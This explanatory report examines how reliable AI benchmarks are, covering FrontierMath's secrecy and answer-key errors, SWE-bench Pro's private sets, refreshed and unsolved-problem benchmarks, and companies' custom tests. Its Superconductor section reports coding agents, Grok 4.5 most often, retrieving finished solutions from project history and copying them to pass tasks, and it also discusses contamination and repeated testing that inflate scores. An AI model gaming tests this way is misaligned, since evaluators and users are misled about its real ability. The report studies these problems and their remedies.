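If the model had memorized solutions, it should have done worse on the held-out problems. It did worse on them in Tiers 1–3 but much better in Tier 4, and Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an older model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out 20.

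These results make a large advantage from access unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to stand out from chance, and in Tier 4 about twice that. The Tier 4 holdout is more convincing because OpenAI has neither the questions nor the solutions. In Tiers 1–3, it has the held-out questions and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

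### Errors in 42% of the problems

Epoch AI knew early on that some problems were faulty. Digital Applied reports that the first human reviews suggested about one in 20 needed correcting. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* put the rate of known, uncorrected errors at 2% but assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem, including answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2.

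According to 量子位, OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI started its own audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher, and version 2 came out on June 12.

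| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Left in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| **Share corrected or removed** | **43%** | **38%** | **42%** |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed similar, which suggests that the errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong and had affected the models about equally. Claude Fable 5 came first on the new version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

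Digital Applied gives the example of GPT-5.5, whose Tier 4 score rose from about 35% to 72.5%. The corrections can barely account for the whole increase. The old score corresponds to 17 of the 48 unpublished problems. If GPT-5.5 had kept all 17 and also passed all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%. The two scores come from different sources and dates, so different settings or luck probably explain part of the increase.

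The errors had also distorted estimates of what models could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI counted 57% of the problems as solved by at least one model. It assumed that 10% had errors and, after allowing for those, judged that about 20% were likely out of reach for the models of the time. But 42% of the problems later proved faulty, which together with the 57% counted as solved makes up nearly the whole benchmark. The two groups probably overlap somewhat, but many of the problems that had looked too hard must have been faulty.

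### Did secrecy delay the discovery?

Secrecy probably delayed the discovery of faults in FrontierMath. Someone with a Claude subscription could spend an afternoon looking for faults in SWE-bench Pro, but only Epoch AI, OpenAI and a limited number of mathematicians could do the same for FrontierMath. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that people who can't see the problems can't interpret the scores either. A big improvement might mean that a model reasons better, or only that many of the problems were easier than their writers thought.

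Publishing the questions might not have helped much, though. One of FrontierMath's public sample problems, from February 2025, had a wording error that Epoch AI fixed only in January 2026. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but their answer did not match the key. SWE-bench Verified had also been public for a year and a half before OpenAI reported how many of its hard tasks were faulty.

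The difficulty of the problems probably mattered at least as much as secrecy. Few people can check a research problem outside their own field, and it may take them days. Once models became good at the problems, their answers offered an easy way to find mistakes, since an answer key is suspect if several strong models agree on a different answer. OpenAI, whose access had caused the controversy, was in a good position to notice this.

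Models used in this way will tend to flag problems where the key disagrees with them and overlook problems where they make the same mistake as the author, so the resulting corrections are more likely to raise scores than to lower them. The mathematicians' checks should prevent wrong corrections, but they don't help with errors that nobody flagged.

### A secret test can still become too easy

When Tier 4 came out, the top score was about 5%. By September 2026, according to 量子位, the leading scores were 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI now considers Tier 4 saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models.

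Astra's 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. If the score covers all 41, the model failed at most one held-out problem, so OpenAI's access to the other solutions can't explain the result. Epoch AI has meanwhile turned to problems that mathematicians have not solved, including the 68 presented in Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*.

### The three parts of SWE-bench Pro

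It is harder to write secret coding tasks from scratch, because a realistic task needs a whole software project around it. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe a different approach. They bought the private code of 18 startups and made 276 tasks from it. The full benchmark has 1,865 tasks. Besides the 731 public ones, there are two private sets:

- The 858 held-out tasks come from 12 other open-source projects. Scale AI keeps these tasks private so it can later check whether models have become too closely adapted to the public ones.
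- The 276 commercial tasks come from the startups. Scale AI publishes models' scores on them but not the code.

The open-source projects have licenses, such as the GPL, that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues hoped this would discourage companies from training on the code. The licenses don't seem to have been much of a barrier, since OpenAI found some signs of contamination when it questioned models about the public tasks. The held-out tasks have the same weakness, because the projects and the fixes are on the web even though the tasks' wording is secret.

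The commercial tasks are therefore the best protected, and models do worse on them. The table shows the percentage of tasks they passed in 2025. The public scores come from runs limited to 50 steps and $2 per task.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
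| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |

Other comparisons make the gap look much larger. Wombatech, a web page that copies Scale AI's leaderboards, lists Claude Sonnet 4's 42.7% on the public tasks beside its 9.1% on the commercial tasks. But according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, the higher score comes from a separate run with no cost limit and up to 250 steps. The commercial run seems to have had the tighter limits, although the paper doesn't say so outright. If so, about 25 of the 34 points come from the limits rather than secrecy.

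In newer results listed by Wombatech, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the public tasks but only 23.4% on the commercial ones. Its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 47.1% on the commercial tasks, just 4.8 points below its public score. It would be odd if one model depended heavily on memorized code and the next hardly did, especially since the tasks had been public for longer when the newer one was trained. Different test settings seem a likelier explanation, but the page gives too little detail to confirm this.

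Even with identical settings, a gap could have causes other than exposure. The commercial tasks involve different software, which may be less well documented or organized in less familiar ways. Results already vary a lot within the public set. Every model fails more than 90% of the tasks from some projects, while certain models pass over half the tasks from others. The eighteen commercial projects could easily be harder by chance. The commercial tasks may also have a different share of unfair tests, and OpenAI's audit covered only the public tasks.

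A better way to detect exposure would be to track the gap between public and held-out scores over time. If newer models kept improving on the public tasks but not on the held-out ones, the difference in difficulty couldn't explain it, because the tasks would be the same. Scale AI built the held-out set, almost half of the benchmark, for this kind of check, but Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro* notes that the company never publishes the results, so outsiders get no benefit from it.

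### Leaks through the test itself

To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the model runs. OpenAI doesn't have a copy of the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems from Epoch AI, but every test of a GPT model on those problems sends them through OpenAI's servers. The problems stay secret only if the company doesn't keep or use them. The evaluator doesn't send the solutions, which gives some protection, but less as models get better at working out the answers.

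An evaluator can test an open model without sending the questions to its developer. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, "for data security". But Fireworks produced so many connection errors that Epoch AI scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems, which made the result less precise. Evaluators can't bypass the developer of a closed model, so they have to trust the developer or get a binding promise about what happens to the data.

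Repeated testing can raise a score even if no one at the company ever sees a question. Imagine that a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a secret test with 100 problems, and all of them have a true solve rate of 50%. The typical random error in each score is

√(0.5 · 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

The best of 20 such scores will be about 59% on average. If the developer releases that version, it will announce 59% for a model that would get about 50% on new problems. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because real versions tend to pass and fail many of the same problems. A developer can also use the scores to make real improvements, for example by learning which training data helps with this type of problem and adding more of it. These gains may not carry over to other work.

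The usual defense is to limit how often anyone can run the test and to save part of it for rare use. OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath weakens this defense even if the company never trains on the questions, because it can test new versions of its models on its own copy as often as it likes, while its competitors have to go through Epoch AI.

Secret questions can also leak through people. Those who write and review a problem know its answer, as do some of the evaluator's staff. Programmers at the startups that sold their code to Scale AI have seen the fixes, and any who use AI coding tools may already have sent parts of the code to a model developer. Evaluators can also come under financial pressure. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4, for instance, but Epoch AI disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish the results whatever they were.

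Some evaluators now keep their questions secret only briefly. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, ran five systems on ten problems between October 2 and 5. Thirty experts graded the solutions on October 8 and 9 without knowing which system had written them. The project took marks off for wrong answers to discourage bluffing. On October 14 it published everything, including the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the system logs.

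A developer would gain little from storing these questions, because the next round has new ones. Outsiders can also look for errors within days instead of years. The main drawback is that the test has only ten problems. The best system solved nine and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, a difference that could easily be luck.

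## Can new or unsolved problems do without secrecy?

First Proof published its questions within two weeks of testing the models, because it no longer needed to keep them secret. Other benchmarks use problems that are public from the start. Some use problems written after a model's training cutoff, which cannot have been in its training data. Others use unsolved problems, which have no answer to leak. Both kinds of test protect well against memorized answers, but they don't prevent faulty grading, and they use up problems quickly.

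### Contest problems sorted by date

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from three programming contest sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and records when each one appeared. A tester can then score a model on problems from any period. Problems published after the model's training cutoff are new to it, and the older ones serve as a comparison.

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) compares scores on LeetCode problems from May 2023 to February 2024. An early DeepSeek model did considerably worse on problems published since September 2023, when it was released. GPT-4o did worse on those published since November 2023, its training cutoff. If the problems had simply become harder, both models' scores should have dropped at the same time. But the two dates are close together, and each two-month window had only about 40 problems. *LiveBench*, the paper on another refreshed benchmark, cites a study by Roberts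 and colleagues in which scores also fell steeply on Codeforces problems published after the training cutoff.

Codesota's *LiveCodeBench* reports that by 2026 leading models were passing more than 80% of the problems in the latest window. Each problem also fits in a single file, so even an uncontaminated score is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a large software project.

### Recent GitHub issues

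SWE-rebench uses the same idea for tasks like those in SWE-bench. It supplied the 110 new tasks that served as a control for SchrodingerRepo. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, describe how their software collects tasks without human help:

1. It starts with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues and keeps about 153,400 that meet conditions similar to SWE-bench's.
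2. A language model reads each project's files and writes installation instructions, then revises them if they fail. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
3. The software runs the tests before and after the human fix, as for SWE-bench, and drops tasks where the fix doesn't turn a failure into a pass.
4. A model trained on the human ratings behind SWE-bench Verified labels each task for clarity, difficulty and fairness of the tests.

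The result was 21,336 tasks, 294 of which formed the benchmark. The researchers run every model five times with the same harness and mark any result that includes issues older than the model.

The last step is the weakest. The labeling model correctly judged whether tests were fair 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label. SWE-rebench therefore probably contains many unfair tests, like those that audits found in the older benchmarks.

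### A before-and-after comparison

Badertdinov and colleagues also compared open models on SWE-bench Verified, whose issues all predate the models' release, and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7 | 21.3 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2 | 21.9 | 13.3 |
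| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

Contamination may explain only part of the drop. People screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while software collected the new ones, so more of the new tasks may be unclear or impossible.

Comparing the two DeepSeek versions removes much of this problem, because both took the same tasks. The March version was 4.5 points better on the old tasks but 0.6 points worse on the new ones:

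extra gain on old tasks = (39.7 − 35.2) − (21.3 − 21.9) = 5.1 points

That could mean the March version had more exposure to SWE-bench but was no better at repairing software. But on SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025, the March version scored 21.7% and the December version 19.1%, which reduces the extra gain to 4.5 − 2.6 = 1.9 points. The published percentages are consistent with sets of just 117 tasks for January and 105 for March and April, so different results from the two windows aren't surprising. The calculation also can't detect any advantage that both versions had from exposure to the old tasks.

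### How much scores move between windows

More recent SWE-rebench results show even larger swings. The January 2026 figures below come from AI-Radar (2026) and the February ones from AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*.

| Model | January, 48 tasks | February, 57 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% |
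| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% |

All five models gained between 13 and 21 points. The February tasks may have been easier, but the testers also dropped a limit of 80 steps per task, according to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* (2026). Nobody could tell from these figures whether a model released between the two windows was better than its predecessor. To find out, a tester would have to run both models on the same tasks under the same rules.

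AI Productivity also notes that the top six models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but nearly six points apart on SWE-rebench, and suggests that contamination had hidden the differences. That is possible, but SWE-rebench had 57 tasks, so six points is a difference of three or four tasks.

### Math competitions and new research papers

MathArena began by testing models on math competitions as soon as they were held. To find out whether older scores were inflated, *MathArena* compares results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, adjusting for difficulty using human contestants' results. Suppose a student had to solve 9 problems to reach the top tenth in 2025 but 10 in 2024. A model that solved 9 in 2025 should solve about 10 of the 2024 problems, and a higher 2024 score would be suspicious.

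Most models beat their expected AIME 2024 score by 10% to 20%, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, by nearly 60%. Memorized answers may not explain the whole gap, since developers may also have used AIME 2024 to choose between model versions. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition run by Harvard and MIT students, which fits the idea that tests leak because they are well known.

The competitions soon became too easy. GPT-5.5 got 97% on both the AIME and HMMT of 2026, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, and the project retired them. It now takes questions from newly published research papers. For its monthly set ArXivMath, a language model rejects about 95% of recent papers based on their abstracts. It then reads the other papers in full, writes questions with a single definite answer, and checks them against the source. A person reviews the remaining questions. One edition takes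 about $100 of model use and a day of human work, far less than commissioning problems from mathematicians.

On the October 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4%, Gemini 4 Argon 83.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 79.8%. A companion test, BrokenArXiv, gives models false statements to prove. In one check with 53 true statements and their false counterparts, GPT-6.1 Sol mixed up true and false in only four answers, all on the same question. Each time it relied on a 1996 "theorem" that the new paper had just refuted, which is strong evidence that the model hadn't seen the paper.

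Across 28 models, scores on ArXivMath and FrontierMath Tier 4 have a correlation of 0.95. So a cheap public test can rank models in much the same order as an expensive secret one, at least when the models differ widely in ability. A high correlation over such a range is weak evidence that the two tests would agree on the order of the top three or four.

### What a date does not guarantee

Outsiders can't check the training cutoffs that developers announce. The cautious approach is to count only problems newer than the model's release, as SWE-rebench does, because the model can't have trained on them. But testers must then wait for new problems before they can score a new model.

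Models nearly always do about equally well on competition editions held before and after the models' release, which MathArena's team finds reassuring. This is weaker evidence against contamination than it seems. Training data usually ends months before a release, so an edition held just before the release may be as new to the model as one held just after it.

A new problem can also resemble an old one. MathArena's researchers searched the web and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME and 1 of the 30 on HMMT. Most were easier problems, and the researchers think the overlap had little effect on the results. ArXivMath's original procedure discarded any question whose answer a model could infer from earlier work cited in the question's source paper. Software projects are harder to keep unfamiliar, because a week-old issue may belong to a project whose code has been public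 for ten years.

Small problem sets make all these comparisons less certain. If a model would solve 80% of such problems in the long run, its score on a 30-problem AIME has a typical random error of about 7 percentage points.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64.2% on the September edition of ArXivMath and 45.7% on October's, while four other models' scores fell by 1 to 7 points. The 95% intervals for Kimi's two scores are 51–77% and 36–56%, so much of its drop could be chance. MathArena calculates these intervals as if repeated attempts at one problem were separate problems, which probably makes some of them too narrow.

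New problems with public answers also need a test environment where models can't look those answers up. The fix for a SWE-rebench task is on GitHub before any model attempts it, and the answer to an ArXivMath question is in a paper that anyone can download. Agents with web access often look for such answers, as Cursor's audit found, so MathArena gives models tools for computation but no internet connection.

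A problem stays new only until models can train on it. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) published 860 of the benchmark's tasks in monthly sets, and models trained later may have seen them all. Testers therefore need a steady supply of new problems and must keep rerunning older models for comparison. MathArena retires each ArXivMath edition after three months, and it skipped the July 2026 edition for lack of money.

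Finally, developers can prepare for a refreshed test without seeing any of its questions. MathArena's team applied its method to older papers to produce almost 6,000 questions, then trained a small Qwen model on answers to them. The model gained 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. Some of this gain may be real mathematical progress, but practice with the format probably helped too. SWE-rebench's 21,336 tasks offer the same kind of practice, and Badertdinov and colleagues published them partly for training.

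### Problems that nobody has solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom catalogs them on a website, which listed 652 as unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 of them for Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős because they seemed especially difficult and interesting. A solution to any of the 68 had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

Unsolved problems have no answer key for a grader to use. An earlier benchmark, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, uses problems whose solution is an object that a program can check, such as a particular graph. Most research problems ask for a proof instead, so *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A model can either prove or disprove the conjecture.

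The model works in one sealed environment, and a program called Comparator checks its proof in another. Comparator accepts the proof only if:

- it proves exactly the statement that Epoch AI supplied, with the same definitions
- it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms
- it passes when Lean's core checks every step again from the beginning

A model that alters its own copy of Lean gains nothing, because only the text of the proof leaves its environment. This protection is much stronger than that of coding benchmarks, where the agent and grader often share a machine. It still depends on Lean having no serious bugs and on the Lean statement matching the original problem.

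A model gets one attempt at each problem and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can read 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none, as did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

Astra also settled the oldest problem in the set, but its solution went over budget, at $405, and so didn't count toward the score. The problem concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

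Epoch AI later gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved one problem in all six attempts but two others in only one of three attempts, so a score from a single attempt depends partly on luck.

Most of the solution to an unsolved problem may already be published. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to known methods, and experts may need a long time to decide how much of a proof is new. This is only a limited problem for a benchmark, because mathematicians also combine known results in new ways.

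### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI used up a good part of the supply of unsolved problems. It posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

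Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that by October 29, 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems had solutions, many of them from this release. A quarter of the benchmark had therefore been solved within three months of its creation. The existing scores remain valid because the latest published training cutoff of any model tested by then was June 2026, before the first solution.

For models with later cutoffs, Epoch AI can leave out the problems solved before the cutoff and compare all models on the rest. If a model's cutoff came after all 17 solutions, at most 51 problems would remain. Astra's score on those would be 0%, because both problems it solved within the budget are among the 17. A new model that solved two of the 51 would score 3.9%, close to Astra's original 3%, even though it would have solved two problems that Astra had not. Scores from before and after the filtering are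 therefore not comparable.

The solved problems are still somewhat useful after their solutions are public. Burnham points out that a later model's failure on a problem that an earlier one solved suggests that the later model is weaker, though success could come from memory.

Epoch AI could add more of Bloom's unsolved problems. But Bloom already picked the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting, and many of the others have attracted little attention from mathematicians. They might be easier, so adding them would change what the score means.

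### What unsolved problems cannot measure

Four of the first five models scored 0%, so the benchmark could not rank them against each other. It gives no credit for partial results, so a model that nearly finds a proof gets the same score as one that makes no progress. It also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would settle another famous problem, though mathematicians might consider that a major advance.

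Models can also fail because translating a proof into Lean can take much more work than writing it. When an OpenAI model solved an earlier Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that work went into formalizing a known result that the written proof could cite. A model might find a correct argument and still reach its spending limit before finishing the translation.

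The problems also cover a narrow range of topics. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which every pair has a different sum. One new idea might be enough to solve several of them and raise the score by up to ten points.

Most users need a different kind of test. A company that wants reliable help with routine calculations or bug reports learns almost nothing from a test on which most models fail every problem. ArXivMath and SWE-rebench are closer to ordinary work and give partial scores, but they need new problems every month.

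## Are custom tests built by one company or team more reliable?

A custom test can be the best guide to how a model will do on a team's own work, but how far to trust it depends largely on who built it and why. A team testing models on its own tasks to choose between them has no reason to favor any of them. A test that a developer builds and quotes in its own launch is less trustworthy, because the developer benefits from a good score and outsiders usually can't check it. Answers to either kind of test can leak, and many of these tests are too small to separate models of similar ability.

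### Why companies build their own tests

Public tests stop being useful once the best models pass nearly everything, as Claude Opus 5 did on SWE-Bench Pro V2. They may also have little to do with a company's work. Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia, still reads public leaderboards but says they don't measure what its product teams need to know, such as whether a model will follow the company's definition of a metric or change code without breaking behavior not mentioned in the prompt.

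A team can also weigh models' performance on its own work against their price. Brown (2026) tested 28 models on 201 real questions put to an internal data-analysis agent at the database company ClickHouse. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 76.6%, and running it on all the questions cost $52. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11 points lower and cost $1.

Developers are under less pressure to game an obscure test. A high rank on SWE-bench helps sell a model, which gives them a reason to train on similar tasks or release whichever version scores best. They had little reason to do either for ClickHouse's 201 questions.

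A custom test's obscurity protects its results only for models whose developers don't have the test. When a developer runs its own test on its own model and on rival models, the rivals have had no chance to prepare, but the developer may have used the test for months to guide its work. This would bias the comparison in favor of the developer's own model.

### What developers disclose about their own tests

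Four recent examples differ a lot in how much outsiders can learn about them. Expert-SWE appeared in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Cursor keeps a public leaderboard for its CursorBench. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode, and *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes it at length. Amazon (2026) used its FMR-Bench to launch the open model Ergo in December.

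| Test | Tasks | Grading | Rival models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-SWE | Coding tasks that would take a person about 20 hours (median estimate) | Not described | No scores |
| CursorBench 4.0 | Ambiguous tasks from real Cursor sessions, involving several files | A correctness score | Scores at several effort settings |
| FrontierCode | 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, with one example in full | Tests, AI judges and limits on the size of a change | Scores on three sets of tasks |
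| FMR-Bench | Tasks from Amazon's businesses, from retail to chip design | Pass rate on the first attempt, or a quality score | Scores for 12 models |

**Expert-SWE** is the hardest to interpret. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%, but OpenAI left the Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro columns blank in its results table. In the same table, Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Pro, 64.3% to 58.6%, and readers can't tell whether Expert-SWE would have reversed that order.

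**CursorBench** can rank Cursor's own model well below its competitors. On the version 4.0 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 57.8%, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 is 73rd of 81 entries with 27.7%. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives Composer 2.5 a score of 63.2% on an earlier version, just behind Claude Opus 4.7's 64.8%. Cursor has since added longer tasks, so the lower score doesn't mean that Composer got worse, and CursorBench scores need to be quoted with a version number.

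**FrontierCode** is described in the most detail. Open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote criteria for whether they would merge a patch. A patch scores zero if it has any "blocker", a fault that would stop the maintainer from merging it. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

In Cognition's published example, an agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that a C++ program prints. When a warning had several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is the same, but the patch fails a blocker. The maintainer has a good reason for this requirement, since a later change to the function wouldn't affect the lines printed directly. But the task description doesn't explain how to handle multi-line warnings,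 so a programmer might fairly object to a score of zero.

Outsiders can have that argument only about tasks they can see, and Cognition doesn't plan to release the full set. They also can't check Cognition's claim that its test marks answers more accurately than SWE-bench Pro. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of wrongly accepted answers in one part of their post, but in another part the 81% figure also includes wrongly rejected answers.

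Cognition later revised the test to score runs zero if they make unfair use of the internet, such as consulting a source that contains the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Keeping the tasks secret can't prevent this, because the projects themselves are public. Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

**FMR-Bench** includes tests of software engineering, very long tasks and code quality. Amazon kept the tasks' data out of training and argues that this makes them the most objective measure of Ergo's performance. The table compares Ergo with its closest open rival and a leading closed model on all the coding tests Amazon reported.

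| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMR-Bench, software engineering | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| FMR-Bench, very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| FMR-Bench, code quality | 32.1 | 28.1 | 49.6 |
| DeepSWE (public) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| ProgramBench (public) | 23.5 | 24.1 | 68.8 |

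Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's tests but on only one of the four public ones. Amazon may have trained Ergo for the kind of work in its tests, or Kimi may have gained from exposure to public tasks. The results for Opus 5.5 don't suggest that Ergo has a general advantage on Amazon's tests, since Opus is 20 points ahead of Ergo on Amazon's software engineering tasks and slightly behind it on DeepSWE. Publishing scores so far above Ergo's also counts in Amazon's favor.

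### Cursor's code in Grok 4.5's training data

A company that owns both a test and a large store of training data can contaminate its model without anyone publishing the test. Cursor, which trained Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI, disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code. Cursor said this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though the exact impact was unclear, and left the score out of the announcement. It removed the code from the training data for later models, and its 4.0 leaderboard lists Grok 4.6 and 4.7 but not Grok 4.5.

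The Cursor data intentionally used to train Grok may also raise its score on CursorBench. That data included trillions of tokens covering how users and agents work with code, and Epoch AI notes that CursorBench's tasks come from real Cursor sessions. Grok could therefore have been trained on many similar requests even if none of the test's tasks were in its data. That training is useful to Cursor's customers, but a company that uses another tool may benefit less.

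Cursor handled the accident well once it found out. But outsiders could hardly have discovered it themselves, because they didn't have the tasks or the training data.

### Agents that copied a team's own solutions

A company's own test can leak too. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran describes a test that the software company Superconductor built from ten of its own merged pull requests. Agents received a description of each change and had to write the code. During an audit, one solution looked suspiciously close to the original. The work log showed that the agent had searched the project's pull requests, found the finished change and copied it into its own working files.

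Superconductor then checked 339 solutions from 38 combinations of model, harness and effort setting. In 49 of them, the agent had retrieved the existing solution. It reused the code directly in 32 cases and used it as a guide in the other 17. Grok 4.5 retrieved the solution in 20 of its 30 attempts, while all the other models together did so in 29 of 309, or about 9%.

The test's obscurity didn't help here, because an agent that can find the answer doesn't need to know the test in advance. In one log, the agent reasoned that the feature already existed in the main version of the project, so it took the code from there.

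Superconductor responded by removing everything after each task's starting point from the project history and blocking access to GitHub. When it reran the affected attempts, it found no retrieved solutions. Grok 4.5 at extra-high effort in Cursor's harness fell from first place to eighth, and Composer 2.5 fell from eighth to 16th. Some of this movement could be luck, since the test has only ten tasks. But the Grok configuration had retrieved solutions on seven of them, so its original first place was very weak evidence of its coding ability.

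Superconductor sells custom benchmarks, so it has an interest in showing that it audits them carefully. But the episode is also embarrassing for the company, because it had already used the test on many agents before it noticed how often the answers leaked.

### How much luck is in a small test

Suppose a model passes 60% of the 30 tasks in a team's test. If the tasks are a random sample of the team's work, the typical random error in the score, called the standard error, is

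standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 · 0.4 / 30) = 0.089, or about 9 points

Here p is the score and n is the number of tasks. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 18 points, so the model's true pass rate could plausibly be between 42% and 78%. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks.

| Number of tasks | 95% margin for a score of 60% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30 points |
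| 30 | 18 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 300 | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

The top score on ClickHouse's 201 questions, 76.6%, has a margin of error of about 6 points. The 11-point gap between Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash is therefore probably real, but a gap of two or three points between models ranked next to each other could easily be luck.

Running each task several times reduces the error but can't remove the part that comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose a model passes half of the team's tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. With 30 tasks, running each one five times instead of once reduces the margin of error from 18 points to 12. Even with unlimited runs, the margin stays near 11 points, because another sample of 30 tasks might contain more of the hard ones.

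A team that only wants to know which of two models is better can do more with the same tasks. An unlucky choice of hard tasks lowers both scores, so much of the error cancels out in the difference. In this invented example, models A and B both take the same 30 tasks:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 10 | 8 |
| **A fails** | 1 | 11 |

A passes 18 tasks (60%) and B passes 11 (37%), a difference of 23 points. If each model had taken its own random set of 30 tasks, the margin for the difference would be

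1.96 · √(0.60 · 0.40 / 30 + 0.37 · 0.63 / 30) = 0.25, or 25 points

The difference would be too small to stand out from chance. With the same tasks for both models, only the nine tasks where they disagree matter. If b is the number that only A passes and c the number that only B passes, the margin is

1.96 · √(((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n) = 1.96 · √((0.30 − 0.054) / 30) = 0.18, or 18 points

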